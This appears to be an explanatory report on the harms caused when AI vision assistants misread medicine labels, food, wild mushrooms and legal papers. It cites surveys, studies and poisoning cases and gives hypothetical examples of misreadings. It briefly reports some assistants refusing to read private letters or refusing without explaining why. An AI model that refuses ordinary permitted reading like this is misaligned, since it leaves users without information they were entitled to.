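# Misreading by AI vision assistants: the harms, and how to confirm before acting on medicines, legal documents and signs

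## What vision assistants do and who depends on them

A vision assistant takes images from a camera and tells its user, in speech or text, what they show. Some are phone apps, some run on smart glasses, and a general chatbot that accepts photographs can do the same job. A few also act on what they read, such as by helping to fill in a form. Blind and low-vision people rely on them most, to read their post and identify medicines and food, though anyone might use one to translate a menu. Be My Eyes (2026), which runs a large service of this kind, estimates that 340 million people worldwide live with blindness or low vision, and that most of them lack tools and support that could make them more independent.

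Vision assistants sometimes misidentify things, either by giving an object the wrong name or by misreading a detail that matters, such as a dose, a date or an amount. Many of these errors do no damage, and those that do are mostly ones the user acts on before anybody notices. It therefore helps to know the steps in a request and where a check could be added.

### One request, from photograph to action

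Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use of vision assistants in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*. They built an app called VisionPal, modelled on Microsoft's Seeing AI, and gave it to 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks. They collected the photographs and conversations from 551 uses.

A user of such an app might photograph a box of tablets to find out their strength. The app sends the photo to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. VisionPal used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The app also sends an instruction that the developers wrote in advance. VisionPal's developers asked for a single sentence that was useful to blind people and left out anything obvious to them. The model might reply with something like "a white box of tablets on a wooden table", which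 is true but doesn't include the strength she needs.

So she asks what strength the tablets are. The app sends the model her question, the same photo and the conversation so far, and the model writes an answer. She can keep asking questions, but the model has only that one photo to work from. If the figure on the box was blurred, she can give the model new evidence about it only by taking another photo.

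She then decides whether to take a tablet, and the app has no part in this last step. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues prudently told their participants not to make any critical decision based on the app alone, but an ordinary user has no researcher there to give that warning.

Participants asked at least one follow-up question in 375 of the 551 entries (68%), typically to get a detail the description had left out or to have a label read word for word. They also used these conversations to identify medicines, confirm doses, look for allergens and check whether food had cooked through. A safeguard that covers only the opening description would therefore miss many of the requests where a mistake would do the most harm.

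### From sighted strangers to live video

The earliest systems relied on people instead of a model. With VizWiz, which researchers introduced in 2010, a blind person photographed something, recorded a spoken question about it and waited for sighted strangers online to reply in text. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Visual Perception* that one photo and one question suit a colour or a label, but not a problem that takes some back and forth. Later services allow this through live video. Be My Eyes, launched in 2015, connects its users to untrained sighted volunteers, and a rival service, Aira, connects them to trained professionals.

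Seeing AI and TapTapSee were among the first apps to name objects or read text without a human helper. Such apps read text with optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns the letters in an image into machine-readable text. Users got a caption or text but could not ask questions about it. In an earlier study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, users rated their satisfaction with a captioning model of that generation at 2.76 out of 5. VisionPal, which uses a newer model and lets users ask follow-up questions, scored 4.13.

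Be My Eyes officially released Be My AI on 25 September 2023. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Xie and colleagues describe it as the first publicly available system built on such a model specifically for people with visual impairments. McDonnall's *Remote Sighted Assistance App Use* reports a 2023 survey of blind and low-vision workers and job seekers, in which 46.9% of the Be My Eyes users had already tried Be My AI. Of the 76 who gave an opinion of it, 75 said something positive. Asked whether they preferred help from a human or from AI, 69.2% said it depended on the task, 28.2% chose a human and 2.6% chose AI. One respondent who liked the descriptions still would not rely on them "for crucial tasks that require a high degree of reliability".

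By late 2026 there are many products to choose from, and most of the older ones are still available. Microsoft's *Seeing AI* is still free on iPhone and Android. Be My Eyes has more than a million blind or low-vision users and ten million volunteers, and offers AI tools alongside them. Google added AI image descriptions to TalkBack, the screen reader on Android phones, in 2024. A year later, in *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more*, it announced that users could ask follow-up questions. In April, Envision (2026), a company that makes apps and glasses for blind people, announced that it was working with Google and the chip designer Arm to describe scenes and answer visual questions on the phone itself.

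AI assistants can now describe live video, as volunteers already did. Google's spoken chatbot, *Gemini Live*, could see through the phone's camera by August 2025. On 1 October 2026 Google added Guided Vision, a mode for blind and low-vision users. It describes the scene in real time, takes questions, and tells the user to pan right, tilt down or step back when it needs a better view (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*). One suggested use is to find a product and then ask for the expiry date on the packet, according to the Ukrainian news item *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (InternetUA, 2026). The item also reports Google's warning not to use the feature for navigation or for detecting obstacles. Apple's nearest equivalent is VoiceOver Live Recognition.

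Smart glasses leave the wearer's hands free. In March Be My Eyes extended its service on Meta's glasses so that a wearer can call a trusted friend or relative by voice and show them the scene (Be My Eyes, 2026). Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz (2026), in *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world*, reported for Reuters that ScribeMe, an app by a blind Egyptian entrepreneur that runs on phones and on Meta's glasses, has thousands of users in 140 countries. On 1 December Donald Overton, a blinded Gulf War veteran, told a committee of the US Congress that AI glasses had given him back his independence. They read him signs, menus and, that day, his own printed testimony. Nieberg (2026), in *A blind Gulf War veteran calls on Congress to expand access*, also reports that a partnership Overton helped set up is to offer free Meta glasses to an estimated 130,000 blind veterans. Overton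 has worked with Meta's engineers since he led a veterans' association, so he is not a neutral witness, but the scheme could bring many new users.

### The 2025 survey

The best figures on who uses these tools, and how often those users are harmed, come from the American Foundation for the Blind, a US non-profit. It surveyed 1,735 American adults between 1 July and 15 October 2025, of whom 1,070 had a disability or health condition and 665 had neither. People could answer online, by phone or in American Sign Language. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), published in March, gives the general results, and *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), published in August, covers visual description.

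That part began with the 705 people who said they had used AI to turn pictures into text or were not sure whether they had. It excluded 10 who skipped the later questions and 73 whose later answers showed they did not use AI this way. That left 622 users: 290 blind or low-vision people, 168 sighted people with other disabilities, and 164 people without disabilities.

Among the blind and low-vision users, 93% had the AI read text. Photos and scenes came next, at 78% each, and then details of objects, such as what is in a can, at 76%. Sighted users also named reading most often, but only 60% of them did it. The larger difference was in frequency: 51% of blind and low-vision users turned to visual description at least once a day, against 9% of sighted users. (The published percentages for the sighted group's frequency of use add up to 110, so at least one of them is wrong. The gap is too wide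 for that to matter much.)

Whether people wanted a machine to read for them depended a good deal on privacy. For sensitive papers, 60% of users would rather have an AI than a human reader, as long as the tool neither saved nor shared the images. If the images went to a technology company, the share fell to 17% among disabled users. Running the model on the phone addresses this worry.

Most users rated the descriptions mostly accurate (57%) or extremely accurate (8%). Another 29% called them somewhat accurate, and only 1% called them not at all accurate. Even so, 90 of the 622 users reported that a mistake had hurt them. That included 61 of the 290 blind and low-vision users (21%) and 29 of the 332 sighted users, with and without other disabilities (9%).

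Silverman and colleagues asked whether the AI had ever made a mistake that hurt people or made their life harder, so the harm figures can include a wasted afternoon as well as a wrong dose. They can also include mistakes by products that have since been replaced. The 21% is a share of people, not of readings, and each person may have asked for hundreds of readings. Someone who uses a tool every day has many more chances to get a bad reading than someone who uses it once a month, so frequency of use must explain some of the gap between blind and sighted users.

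The survey's respondents were volunteers, so the figures describe the people who answered and only loosely suggest what holds for blind Americans in general. The foundation invited the public to take part, and Baguhn (2025), in *Expanding the Evidence Base*, a set of slides for an AI conference, urged the audience to fill in the survey while it was still open. Some 72% of respondents had at least a bachelor's degree. With random samples of this size, the margins of error would be about five percentage points for the blind group and three for the sighted group, and chance could not explain the gap. The number of disabled users describing harm fell from 91 in the March report to 75 in the August report, perhaps because the August report had a stricter rule on who counted as a user.

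These answers cover only harms that people knew about. A person who took the wrong tablet, felt nothing and never found out would have answered no. The survey may therefore understate how often people act on a wrong reading. It may also overstate serious harm, because it counts annoyances, and it cannot show which effect is larger. The results are still enough to justify safeguards, because they support the conclusion that harm from a misreading is fairly common among regular users, and blind respondents reported it more than twice as often as sighted ones.

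### The reader who cannot see the original

Hanuschock and Silverman offer two reasons for the gap. Blind users use the tools for more serious tasks, such as reading financial and medical papers, and they cannot look at the item to check the description. The second reason is the central difficulty of the subject. The people who most need a label read to them are those who can't check the answer by sight, and an answer with the wrong dose sounds just as fluent as one with the right dose.

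Users' satisfaction and trust are poor guides to accuracy. In the VisionPal study, users gave the app's answers an average of 3.76 out of 5 for trust, although about a fifth of the answers to their follow-up questions were wrong. Low satisfaction scores were rare and typically came when the user already had some idea of the correct answer or soon discovered it. One man gave the lowest score after finding out, while boarding a plane, that the app had misread his seat number. He might well have given a five if the app had made the same kind of mistake in the small print of a letter, where he would have been less likely to notice it.

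The foundation's survey shows a similar pattern. Disabled users were more likely than nondisabled users to call visual descriptions mostly accurate (59% against 52%), but less likely to say the same of AI captions of speech. Silverman and colleagues take this to mean that disabled people catch caption errors more easily than description errors. That is plausible, but most of the disabled people who used descriptions were blind or had low vision, whereas only 54 of the 527 who used captions were deaf or hard of hearing, and the rest could hear what the captions got wrong.

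### Four kinds of failure

Two terms are useful in sorting the mistakes. A hallucination is a statement by the model that the image does not support. An abstention is a reply in which the assistant declines to answer instead of guessing. Hallucinations are always errors, but an abstention can be the best possible reply to a blurred photo. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues sorted answers into seven grades, from correct to ignored. For deciding on safeguards, four kinds of failure are enough:

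- Wrong item. The assistant takes one thing for another. VisionPal described a charger for watch batteries as a dial for adjusting volume or light.
- Right item, wrong detail. The assistant recognises the thing and misreads something on it, as with the seat number, or a recipe with the wrong cooking time. Most of the answer is true, which makes the false part easy to believe.
- Omission. Everything in the answer is correct, but something that the user needed is missing. A reading of a medicine label that leaves out the warning about alcohol contains no false word. Length is no protection: Mirchandani (2026), in *AI can describe a picture*, reports a University of Maryland study in which Be My AI often gave blind users long answers without the specific information they were after.
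- Silence without a reason. The request times out, the reply ignores the question, or the assistant refuses and does not explain why. The user can't tell whether to take another photo, put the question differently or find a person to ask.

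## Harm from misread medicines and food

Harm from a misread medicine label usually comes from one of six mistakes: the wrong medicine, the wrong strength, the wrong frequency, the wrong route into the body, a missed expiry date or a missed allergen. The last two also apply to food. The six mistakes differ considerably in how much harm they can cause and how likely the user is to notice them.

### Six mistakes on a label

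Look-alike drug names were a problem for pharmacists long before AI vision assistants existed. Hydralazine lowers blood pressure, while hydroxyzine is an antihistamine that makes people drowsy. Both come as 25 mg tablets, so reading the strength correctly doesn't reveal that the name is wrong. Someone who takes the wrong one also misses the medicine they need.

A common error in reading a medicine's strength is to be wrong by a factor of ten. An assistant that misses a faint decimal point can read 2.5 as 25, or 1.0 as 10. Medication-safety bodies therefore tell prescribers to write 1 mg rather than 1.0 mg, and 0.5 mg rather than .5 mg. Reading a strength too low can be as dangerous as reading it too high. Suppose a clinic tells a woman to take 5 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, and her assistant reads a box of 10 mg tablets as 1 mg. She takes five tablets, so she gets 50 mg, ten times her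 dose, and risks serious bleeding.

A misread dosing frequency matters most with the few medicines that people do not take every day. Doctors prescribe methotrexate once a week for rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis. Patients who took it daily by mistake have died, because too much of it stops the bone marrow from making blood cells. People take most other tablets daily, so a user who hears the assistant say "once daily" has little reason to question it.

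Route errors include putting ear drops in an eye or swallowing something meant for the skin. Users can often catch these errors by the shape of the container, but small dropper bottles feel much alike. A missed expiry date is usually the mildest of the six errors, since most medicines lose strength slowly, but it matters for insulin or for an adrenaline injector that has to work the first time. An allergen is typically missed because the assistant reads out only part of the ingredients list and the user takes it for the whole.

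The same error does far more harm with some medicines than with others. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit, publishes lists of high-alert medicines, which are especially likely to cause serious harm when used in error. Its list for use outside hospitals includes insulin, opioids, blood thinners, methotrexate and children's liquid medicines that need measuring.

The warfarin and methotrexate examples are hypothetical for vision assistants. The errors users have reported are mostly stranger and less harmful.

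### What users have reported about medicines

One respondent to the American Foundation for the Blind's 2025 survey used AI to read the instructions on a tube of skin medicine, and the assistant answered, "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day." Hanuschock and Silverman describe this under the harms that users suffered, but it was a near miss because the respondent knew at once that the answer was wrong. The respondent now plans to confirm such readings with a person.

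The answer was safe because it was too absurd to believe. If the assistant had told the same person to apply a strong steroid cream four times a day instead of once, nothing about the tube would have revealed the mistake. Since people report only the errors they catch, absurd errors are probably overrepresented in the reported cases.

In March 2025, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026, *It's trained by non-disabled people*) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision Americans who regularly used AI to describe images, asking whether they would turn to AI or to a sighted person for various tasks. For reading a medicine label, 39 said they would rely on AI alone most or almost all of the time, although several of the tools warn against it. The number was higher for food labels (59) and lower for allergens (32) and expiry dates (23).

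These answers are hard to reconcile with another result, in which 46 of the 86 respondents leaned towards a human when safety mattered most. Privacy may explain part of the difference, because 48 preferred AI when personal privacy mattered most, and a prescription can reveal a good deal about a person. Respondents may also not think of a familiar medicine as a safety question. Either way, a general belief that humans are safer does not stop many people from using AI to read a particular label.

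Some respondents had caught the AI misreading their medicines. One wrote that it had given "completely different names of medicines" from those on the packet. Garg and colleagues also quote two explanations of how people noticed such errors. In one, the AI named a medicine the user knew they had never had. In the other, the user noticed that the prescriptions were taking "way too long to finish" and phoned the pharmacy.

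The phone call is the more worrying of the two. A course of tablets lasts too long when the patient takes too few, so this person had probably been under-dosing for some time because of a wrong reading, which would be an actual medication error. The quotation doesn't include the name of the medicine or the consequences, so the case can't be counted as a confirmed injury.

Both users had outside knowledge, either of their own prescriptions or of how long a bottle should last. They would have had neither with a new medicine. More than half of the 86 said they rarely or never checked a product description with a sighted person. Errors are also hard to notice without sighted help. Garg and colleagues cite an experiment by Hong and Kacorri in which blind participants used a prototype to recognise cans, bags of crisps and other common foods. The participants noticed only about half of its mistakes,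 even after several attempts, possibly because the items were so similar in shape and size.

The survey's respondents came largely through the mailing lists of blindness organisations, more than 80% had a degree, and all used AI regularly. The survey shows what engaged users do, but it is weak evidence of what older people who recently lost their sight and take many medicines do.

### Allergens and spoiled food

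Another of Garg's respondents reported that an assistant had identified canned pears as canned peaches. Her husband is very allergic to peaches, and she thought he would probably have needed an injection if he had eaten from the wrong can. That risk is hypothetical, and the error she described was a safe one, since a household that thinks pears are peaches will keep them away from him. The reverse error, reading peaches as pears, would be dangerous, and she had good reason to fear that the assistant would make that mistake too.

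Other respondents did encounter potentially dangerous errors. One had frozen shrimp described as frozen chicken, which could be serious for anyone with a shellfish allergy, though there is no sign that anyone in that household had one. Respondents also had garlic powder described as turmeric and agave nectar as maple syrup. Accurate descriptions that left out something critical were more common than completely made-up ones. On a six-point frequency scale, where 6 meant very frequently, missing information averaged 3.8 and made-up descriptions 2.7. Some errors were obvious, such as green beans described as spark plugs. Missing information is harder to detect, so it may well be the worse problem for someone with an allergy.

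Judging whether food has gone off is a different task, because there may be no text to read. In *Visual Language Model-based Food Safety Support*, Hansen, Setia and colleagues (2025) showed four models 120 photographs of fresh and rotten food, asking of each, "Is this safe to eat?" The table gives the results as counts, and subtraction gives the number of fresh items called unsafe.

| Model | Right | Rotten food called safe | Fresh food called unsafe | No definite answer |
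|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisPercep | 105 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| ChatGPT-4 Vision | 101 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 101 | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 56 | 16 | 4 | 44 |

VisPercep was the most accurate, but it called rotten food safe 13 times as often as ChatGPT-4 Vision did, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen the more dangerous product. ChatGPT made this error less often because it declined to answer for some photographs. It was wrong on two of the 103 photographs for which it did answer.

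A second, harder test used 352 time-lapse images of 16 foods as they spoiled, and five people voted on when each food stopped being safe. ChatGPT's accuracy fell to 71%, and it called food safe 14 times after it had stopped being safe by that vote. Gemini was more accurate, at 81%, but made 20 such errors. VisPercep made 96 and LLaVA 127. These figures are probably more relevant than those from the first test, because people are most likely to ask about borderline food.

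All four models are now old, and current ones may do much better. But even a better model would be judging from a photograph, which carries no smell and cannot show the bacteria that cause most food poisoning. The five people who set the standard also judged by eye. A blind cook who smells the milk has evidence that the model lacks. The study reports no injuries from misjudged food, since it tested only photographs and gave nobody food to eat.

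### Poisonings from wild mushrooms

The confirmed injuries come from wild mushrooms, and the people poisoned were, as far as the reports show, sighted. They could examine the mushrooms but did not know enough to tell that the answer was wrong. A blind user with a medicine box is similarly unable to check the answer, because they cannot see the box.

In November 2025 a man in his seventies picked mushrooms in Nara Prefecture, Japan, thinking they were shiitake or oyster mushrooms. According to SoraNews24's *Wakayama senior uses AI to identify wild mushrooms, gets poisoned shortly after* (2025), he tried to show them to botanical garden staff, who were unavailable. He then sent a photo to an AI, which identified them as either shiitake or oyster mushrooms and edible. He began to vomit about half an hour after eating them, then went to hospital and recovered. A natural history museum and the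 city's health office later identified the mushrooms as tsukiyotake, a poisonous species often mistaken for edible ones.

In June 2026, a family of three in Wuhan ate poisonous mushrooms after checking them with an AI. *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU* (2026), from the *People's Daily* health service, 人民日报健康客户端, reports that the parents had picked mushrooms for years and photographed these only to be sure. The AI did not warn them that the mushrooms were poisonous. All three fell ill, and the couple's nine-year-old son went into intensive care with liver readings that peaked at more than 100 times the normal level. (The article's headline mentions a four-year-old girl, but its text describes the boy.) *AI判定蘑菇有没有毒靠谱吗？* (2026), from the news portal 新浪网, identifies the mushroom as *Amanita fuliginea*, which contains amatoxins, and reports that the boy spent eight days in intensive care.

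False reassurance is especially harmful when mushrooms contain amatoxins. Vomiting and diarrhoea begin six to twelve hours after the meal and may then stop for a day or two while the poison damages the liver. The boy's doctor said that his parents at first hoped for the best and did not have him admitted. Families who believe the mushrooms were safe have another reason to wait. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*, a medical review, warns that recognition apps may delay treatment in this way.

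In both cases the forager already had a guess and used the AI to check it. The Japanese man had gone to the experts first. The assistant caused harm by confirming a mistake that an expert would probably have caught.

Two more Chinese cases from 2026 led to kidney failure. In August, the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报 reported in *“经AI认证为无毒”，一人吃完野蘑菇进了ICU* (2026) that a man in Zhuji had cooked mushrooms from near his home after an AI called them non-toxic. He needed intensive care for kidney failure and muscle breakdown, but recovered. The report does not name the AI, so nobody can check its answer.

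The other case, in June, is less clear-cut. The OECD's *AI Misidentification of Mushroom Leads to User Poisoning in China* (2026) reports that a user of Doubao, a chatbot from the company behind Douyin, suffered acute kidney failure. A vice-president of the company acknowledged that Doubao had named an edible mushroom, but he quoted the rest of the answer, which mentioned a highly poisonous lookalike and strongly advised against eating the mushrooms if they were wild. If the company's account of its own product is accurate, the answer included advice that would have prevented the injury, but the user acted on the misidentification.

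Identification apps caused this kind of harm before chatbots did. In *Using AI to spot edible mushrooms could kill you*, a *Washington Post* article, Hunter describes an Oregon family who went to hospital in 2015 after an identification app indicated that their mushrooms were safe, and an Ohio man who fell seriously ill in 2022 after a similar error.

### How well AI can identify a mushroom

Tests suggest that such errors are still common. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023) found that the best of three apps correctly identified 49% of specimens and 44% of the poisonous ones. A more recent study in *npj Science of Food* tested 12 tools on more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. The best was wrong almost one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten, according to *Mushroom foragers warned against using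 AI apps for identification*. *Plant identification applications do not reliably identify toxic and edible plants* (Long, Townesmith and colleagues, 2023) bases its conclusion on tests of several popular apps in the American Midwest.

The company Quesma tested newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 1,040 photographs with expert-verified labels. Most errors were harmless, such as mistaking one milkcap mushroom for another, but some were dangerous. Across all models, 46% of answers for the death cap were correct and 17% gave an edible species. For the fool's funnel, which is also deadly, 30% were correct and 49% gave an edible species. The models sometimes mistook deadly webcaps for chanterelles, an error that has killed foragers.

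These figures pool strong models with weak ones, and Gemini's models did clearly better than the rest. Quesma also asked only for a list of Latin names, so the models could not add a warning. In ordinary use they often do. When a Chinese reporter put the question to several popular chatbots in August, all of them replied that they could not reliably identify poisonous mushrooms. The test measures how often the models give the wrong name, which is only one factor in how often people get hurt.

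Untrained people are much worse at naming mushrooms than the best tools. In *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, German laypeople identified an average of two out of 12 local species and judged edibility correctly for 36% of them. But most people who can't name a mushroom don't eat it, so a tool that is right six times out of seven can still raise the number of poisonings if it persuades enough of them to start eating wild mushrooms.

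It is uncertain whether this is already happening on a large scale. The poison centre in Bordeaux recorded 211 mushroom poisonings in its region in October 2026, compared with 74 a year earlier. *Cueillette de champignons* (Leduc, 2026) blames recognition apps for the rise but does not say how many cases involved one. *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* (Yang, 2026) is more cautious and reports only a suspicion among French specialists.

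Weather alone could cause a jump like this. When French cases doubled in the late summer of 2023, Euronews (2023) reported that rain had brought the picking season forward. Mushroom poisonings were also common before chatbots could process photographs. French centres recorded 10,625 between 2010 and 2017, and Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Plus de 1 000 personnes intoxiquées aux champignons chaque année en métropole* reports a yearly average of about 30 severe cases and three deaths.

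Poison centres have established that apps contributed to some mushroom poisonings in France. Service Public's *Mushroom picking* (2026), a French government notice, states that in some cases an app had misidentified the mushroom and so contributed to the confusion. A government statement published by the Assemblée nationale made the same point about some of the poisonings of 2020. The problem therefore goes back at least six years, but the figures don't show that apps caused the surge of 2026.

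The lack of confirmed medicine injuries is weak evidence that they are rare, so it doesn't show that medicines are a minor danger compared with mushrooms. Mushroom poisoning is sudden and sends people to hospital, where doctors ask what the patient ate and why. Someone who takes the wrong blood pressure tablet for a month may feel a little dizzy, and their doctor has no particular reason to ask whether an app read the label.

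### How people managed before

An assistant that makes mistakes may still be safer than what it replaces. Giles, Panagioti and colleagues (2021) write in *Visual impairment and medication safety* that people with sight loss already face a higher risk of medication errors than people without it. Small print is one reason. *ClereMed*, a 2014 study of a screening tool, cites research in which moderate simulated sight loss prevented people from reading ordinary prescription labels accurately. A review, *Advanced Drug Delivery Strategies in Geriatric Patients with Polypharmacy*, also lists difficulty telling packages apart, measuring liquids and checking expiry dates.

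Many people manage their medicines with help or with a system of their own. TRICARE's *Managing Medications*, advice from the US military's health programme, recommends large-print or braille labels, tactile marks, pill organisers and electronic labels that a device reads aloud. These methods have an advantage over a photograph because a pharmacist or the user sets them up once, with the right medicine in hand, and the medicine doesn't have to be identified again at each dose. They can also fail, for instance if someone fills the organiser wrongly.

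In a Saudi survey, *Pharmaceutical Services for Visually Impaired Patients*, 77.5% of visually impaired participants had some difficulty reading medicine packages. Relatives helped 41.9% of them, and 32.3% used no specific method. The percentages imply a sample of only about 31 people. Most were under 40 and nearly all lived with family, so older people who live alone may well be worse off.

None of these studies measured how many errors people make per hundred doses with and without an assistant. They mostly count difficulties, and a person who has difficulty with a label may still take the right tablet. Until someone measures this, any judgment of whether an assistant helps must depend on what it replaces. A reading that is usually right is probably an improvement for someone who would otherwise guess between two similar boxes, but someone who gives up a pharmacist's electronic label for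 a phone camera is probably worse off.

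## Harm from misread legal papers and signs

Misread legal papers usually harm people by causing them to miss something they needed to do, such as answering a court in time. The damage can take weeks to appear, and by then it may be hard to undo. A misread sign can cause harm within seconds. Safeguards that rely on checking the reading can therefore work for someone holding a letter, but mostly not for someone standing at a kerb.

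### One letter and four wrong readings

An official letter may run to several pages, but the consequences usually depend on a few details: the deadline, the amount, the names and addresses, any "not" or "unless", and the place for a signature. This invented court notice contains most of them:

> To Maria Lopez, 14 Hill Street, Apartment 3B. Your landlord has asked this court to evict you for $1,850 in unpaid rent. You must file a written answer with the court by 13 March. A phone call does not count as an answer. If you file nothing by that date, the court may order you to leave without a hearing, unless you have paid the full amount. Page 1 of 2.

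Suppose Maria is blind and asks an assistant to read the notice. Any of these readings could lose her the apartment:

| What Maria hears | Error | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| "You must file a written answer with the court by 18 March." | Wrong date | Files on 17 March, four days late |
| "A phone call does count as an answer." | Dropped "not" | Phones the court and files nothing |
| "Your landlord says you owe $1,850 in rent and has contacted the court about it." | Summary without the deadline | Starts saving up the money |
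| "Write a reply by 13 March", in her first language | Mistranslation | Writes to her landlord |

The wrong date and the dropped "not" are transcription errors, so the words Maria hears differ from the words on the page. The summary omits the one thing she has to do. In the mistranslation, the assistant read the English correctly but missed that "answer" here means a formal court document. If Maria asked the assistant to read the letter word for word, she would probably hear the deadline that the summary left out, but she might well hear the wrong date, 18 March, again.

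Misreading other details can do similar damage. If Maria hears $1,350 and pays that, she hasn't paid the full amount, so the exception doesn't protect her. If she hears "Apartment 3E", she may pass the notice to a neighbour. Dates written in figures are also ambiguous, since 04/05 means 5 April in the United States and 4 May in Britain.

The second page might contain the court's address and the form she has to sign. A sighted reader would notice "Page 1 of 2" and turn the sheet over. Maria can count sheets by touch, but she can't feel whether there is print on the back, and the assistant can read only the side in the photograph.

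The words beside a signature line also matter, because they determine the signer's role. A person who witnesses a friend's lease owes nothing, but a guarantor promises to pay the rent if the friend doesn't. An assistant could read every clause correctly and still miss the word "guarantor" under the signature line.

Real deadlines can be as short as Maria's. California tenants have only ten days to respond to an eviction summons, and an analysis from the California Legislature warns that they often lose by default, without a hearing. KCRW's *Why so many Californians lose their evictions before trial* describes a Los Angeles family who lost because they did not respond within five business days, the limit at the time. Courts can delay or cancel an eviction afterwards, but this is rare, according to Disability Rights California's *Eviction*, a guide for tenants. Nobody has blamed AI for that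 family's missed deadline, but a tenant who relied on a misread date could lose in the same way.

### Cases involving real papers

In the clearest documented case, a respondent to the American Foundation for the Blind's 2025 survey used an AI tool to help read and complete tax forms that did not work with a screen reader. The tool "provided some very incorrect information", which would have led to "serious tax filing mistakes" if the respondent had not checked it with a human. This was a near miss, like the instruction to chew a skin medicine, which Hanuschock and Silverman also report, but the tax errors were apparently believable enough that it took another person to find them.

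The published account doesn't include the wrong entries or establish whether the tool misread the form or misunderstood the tax rules. A clearer photograph might have prevented a misreading, but not a misunderstanding of the rules.

Silverman and colleagues report that AI captions of speech showed another respondent the wrong date for their own citizenship ceremony. The error was in transcribing speech, not reading text, but it still shows how much can depend on one detail. It is unclear whether the person missed the ceremony.

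Few other cases are documented, and no published case appears to show that a vision assistant made its user lose money or a right by misreading a benefits letter or a contract. As with medicines, the lack of cases is weak evidence of safety. If a tenant misses a deadline because an assistant misread the date, the court file shows that the tenant did not answer but usually not why, and the tenant may never learn of the error. People also have good reasons to keep their debts and benefits private. Some assistants have refused to read private letters at all, which would reduce misreadings but also leave the user without the information.

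*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024), an interview study of 26 blind people who often used visual assistance apps, found that the apps failed on documents with complex layouts. Tax forms and benefits letters often have such layouts, with boxes and columns.

There is a longer record of harm involving immigration papers, but it mostly concerns software that translated speech or typed text rather than camera images. In 2023, Context, a news service of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, described the case of Carlos, a Brazilian asylum seeker who could not read and spent six months in detention. While detained in California, he dictated his application into a tablet and relied on an app to translate it. The version that reached the court had the wrong city and state, and some of its sentences were reversed. The translator who later helped him thinks his early attempts to get released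 were rejected because of these errors.

In another case, a mistranslated pronoun may have led a US court to reject a Pashto-speaking refugee's claim. The court's reason was that her accounts did not match. She had told interviewers that she went through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to put other people there. A news story preserved by the AI Incident Database reports that a translation tool had changed "I" to "we". Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* describes a third case, in which a woman said she had been abused by "mi jefe", which can be a colloquial term for one's father. Translation software rendered it as "my boss", and she was initially denied asylum.

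All three cases come from Respond Crisis Translation, a network of human translators that campaigns against unsupervised machine translation. Its members saw the documents, so they are well placed to find the errors, but they also have an interest in showing that machine translation causes harm. One of them estimated that it had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan asylum cases he had worked on. People probably came to him because something had already gone wrong, so the figure is weak evidence about asylum cases in general.

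CRLA (2026), a legal aid organisation for California's rural poor, complained in August to the governing body of the state's courts that a translation program used in the courts had produced messages such as "Sting the judge to reduce a fever". That error is obvious, but the program also turned DUI (driving under the influence) into IUD (a contraceptive device), which a person who didn't know either abbreviation might not notice. According to CRLA, many people left with incorrect or incomplete information about their cases. One office gave a Dari-speaking survivor of domestic violence restraining order forms in English and told her to use Google Translate.

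It is often hard to tell how much the software is to blame. Documented's *Chinese Tenants Are Stranded at NYC Housing Court Without Language Support* (2024) describes a tenant named Chen who filed six motions against her landlords. The judge denied them all for improper service, which included using certified instead of regular mail and posting the letter a day late. Chen had no Mandarin interpreter to explain the instructions and had used a translation app to get help from a court clerk. The app may have mistranslated the clerk, or the clerk may never have mentioned the type of mail. Chen said the letter was late because the paperwork had taken her so long.

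Vision-language models have also performed worse in languages other than English. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, took 500 questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs and translated them into 34 languages. The most accurate model in English scored 75.6% in that language but only 16.9% across the others, partly because it kept answering in English. The best score in the other languages was 44.9%. These were small, freely available models that are now old, and the questions were about everyday photographs. Today's leading models are probably much better, but good results in English do not show that a product is safe for someone who needs it in another language, such as Pashto.

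### When the signer heard the wrong words

English and American courts start from a general duty to read, so a signature normally binds the signer even if they never read the contract. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), an English court held a café owner to small print she had not read in her contract for a cigarette machine. Blind people have a similar duty to have the paper read to them. New York's highest court held in *Pimpinello v Swift* (1930) that failing to do this is as negligent as failing to read a paper one could have read.

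A narrow exception covers people who had the paper read to them incorrectly. Lawyers call it *non est factum*, Latin for "it is not my deed". If the defence succeeds, the document is void, as if the signer had never signed it.

The defence began with people who could not read. In *Thoroughgood's Case* (1582), a bystander told an illiterate landowner that a deed only released a tenant from overdue rent. He sealed it, but it gave away his rights in the land. The court held that the deed did not bind him, regardless of who had misread it. In *Foster v Mackinnon* (1869), an elderly man with poor eyesight signed a bill of exchange that would make him liable for £3,000, after being told it was a guarantee. The judges said that such a signature has no force, even without fraud, because "the mind of the signer did not accompany the signature", provided the signer was not negligent.

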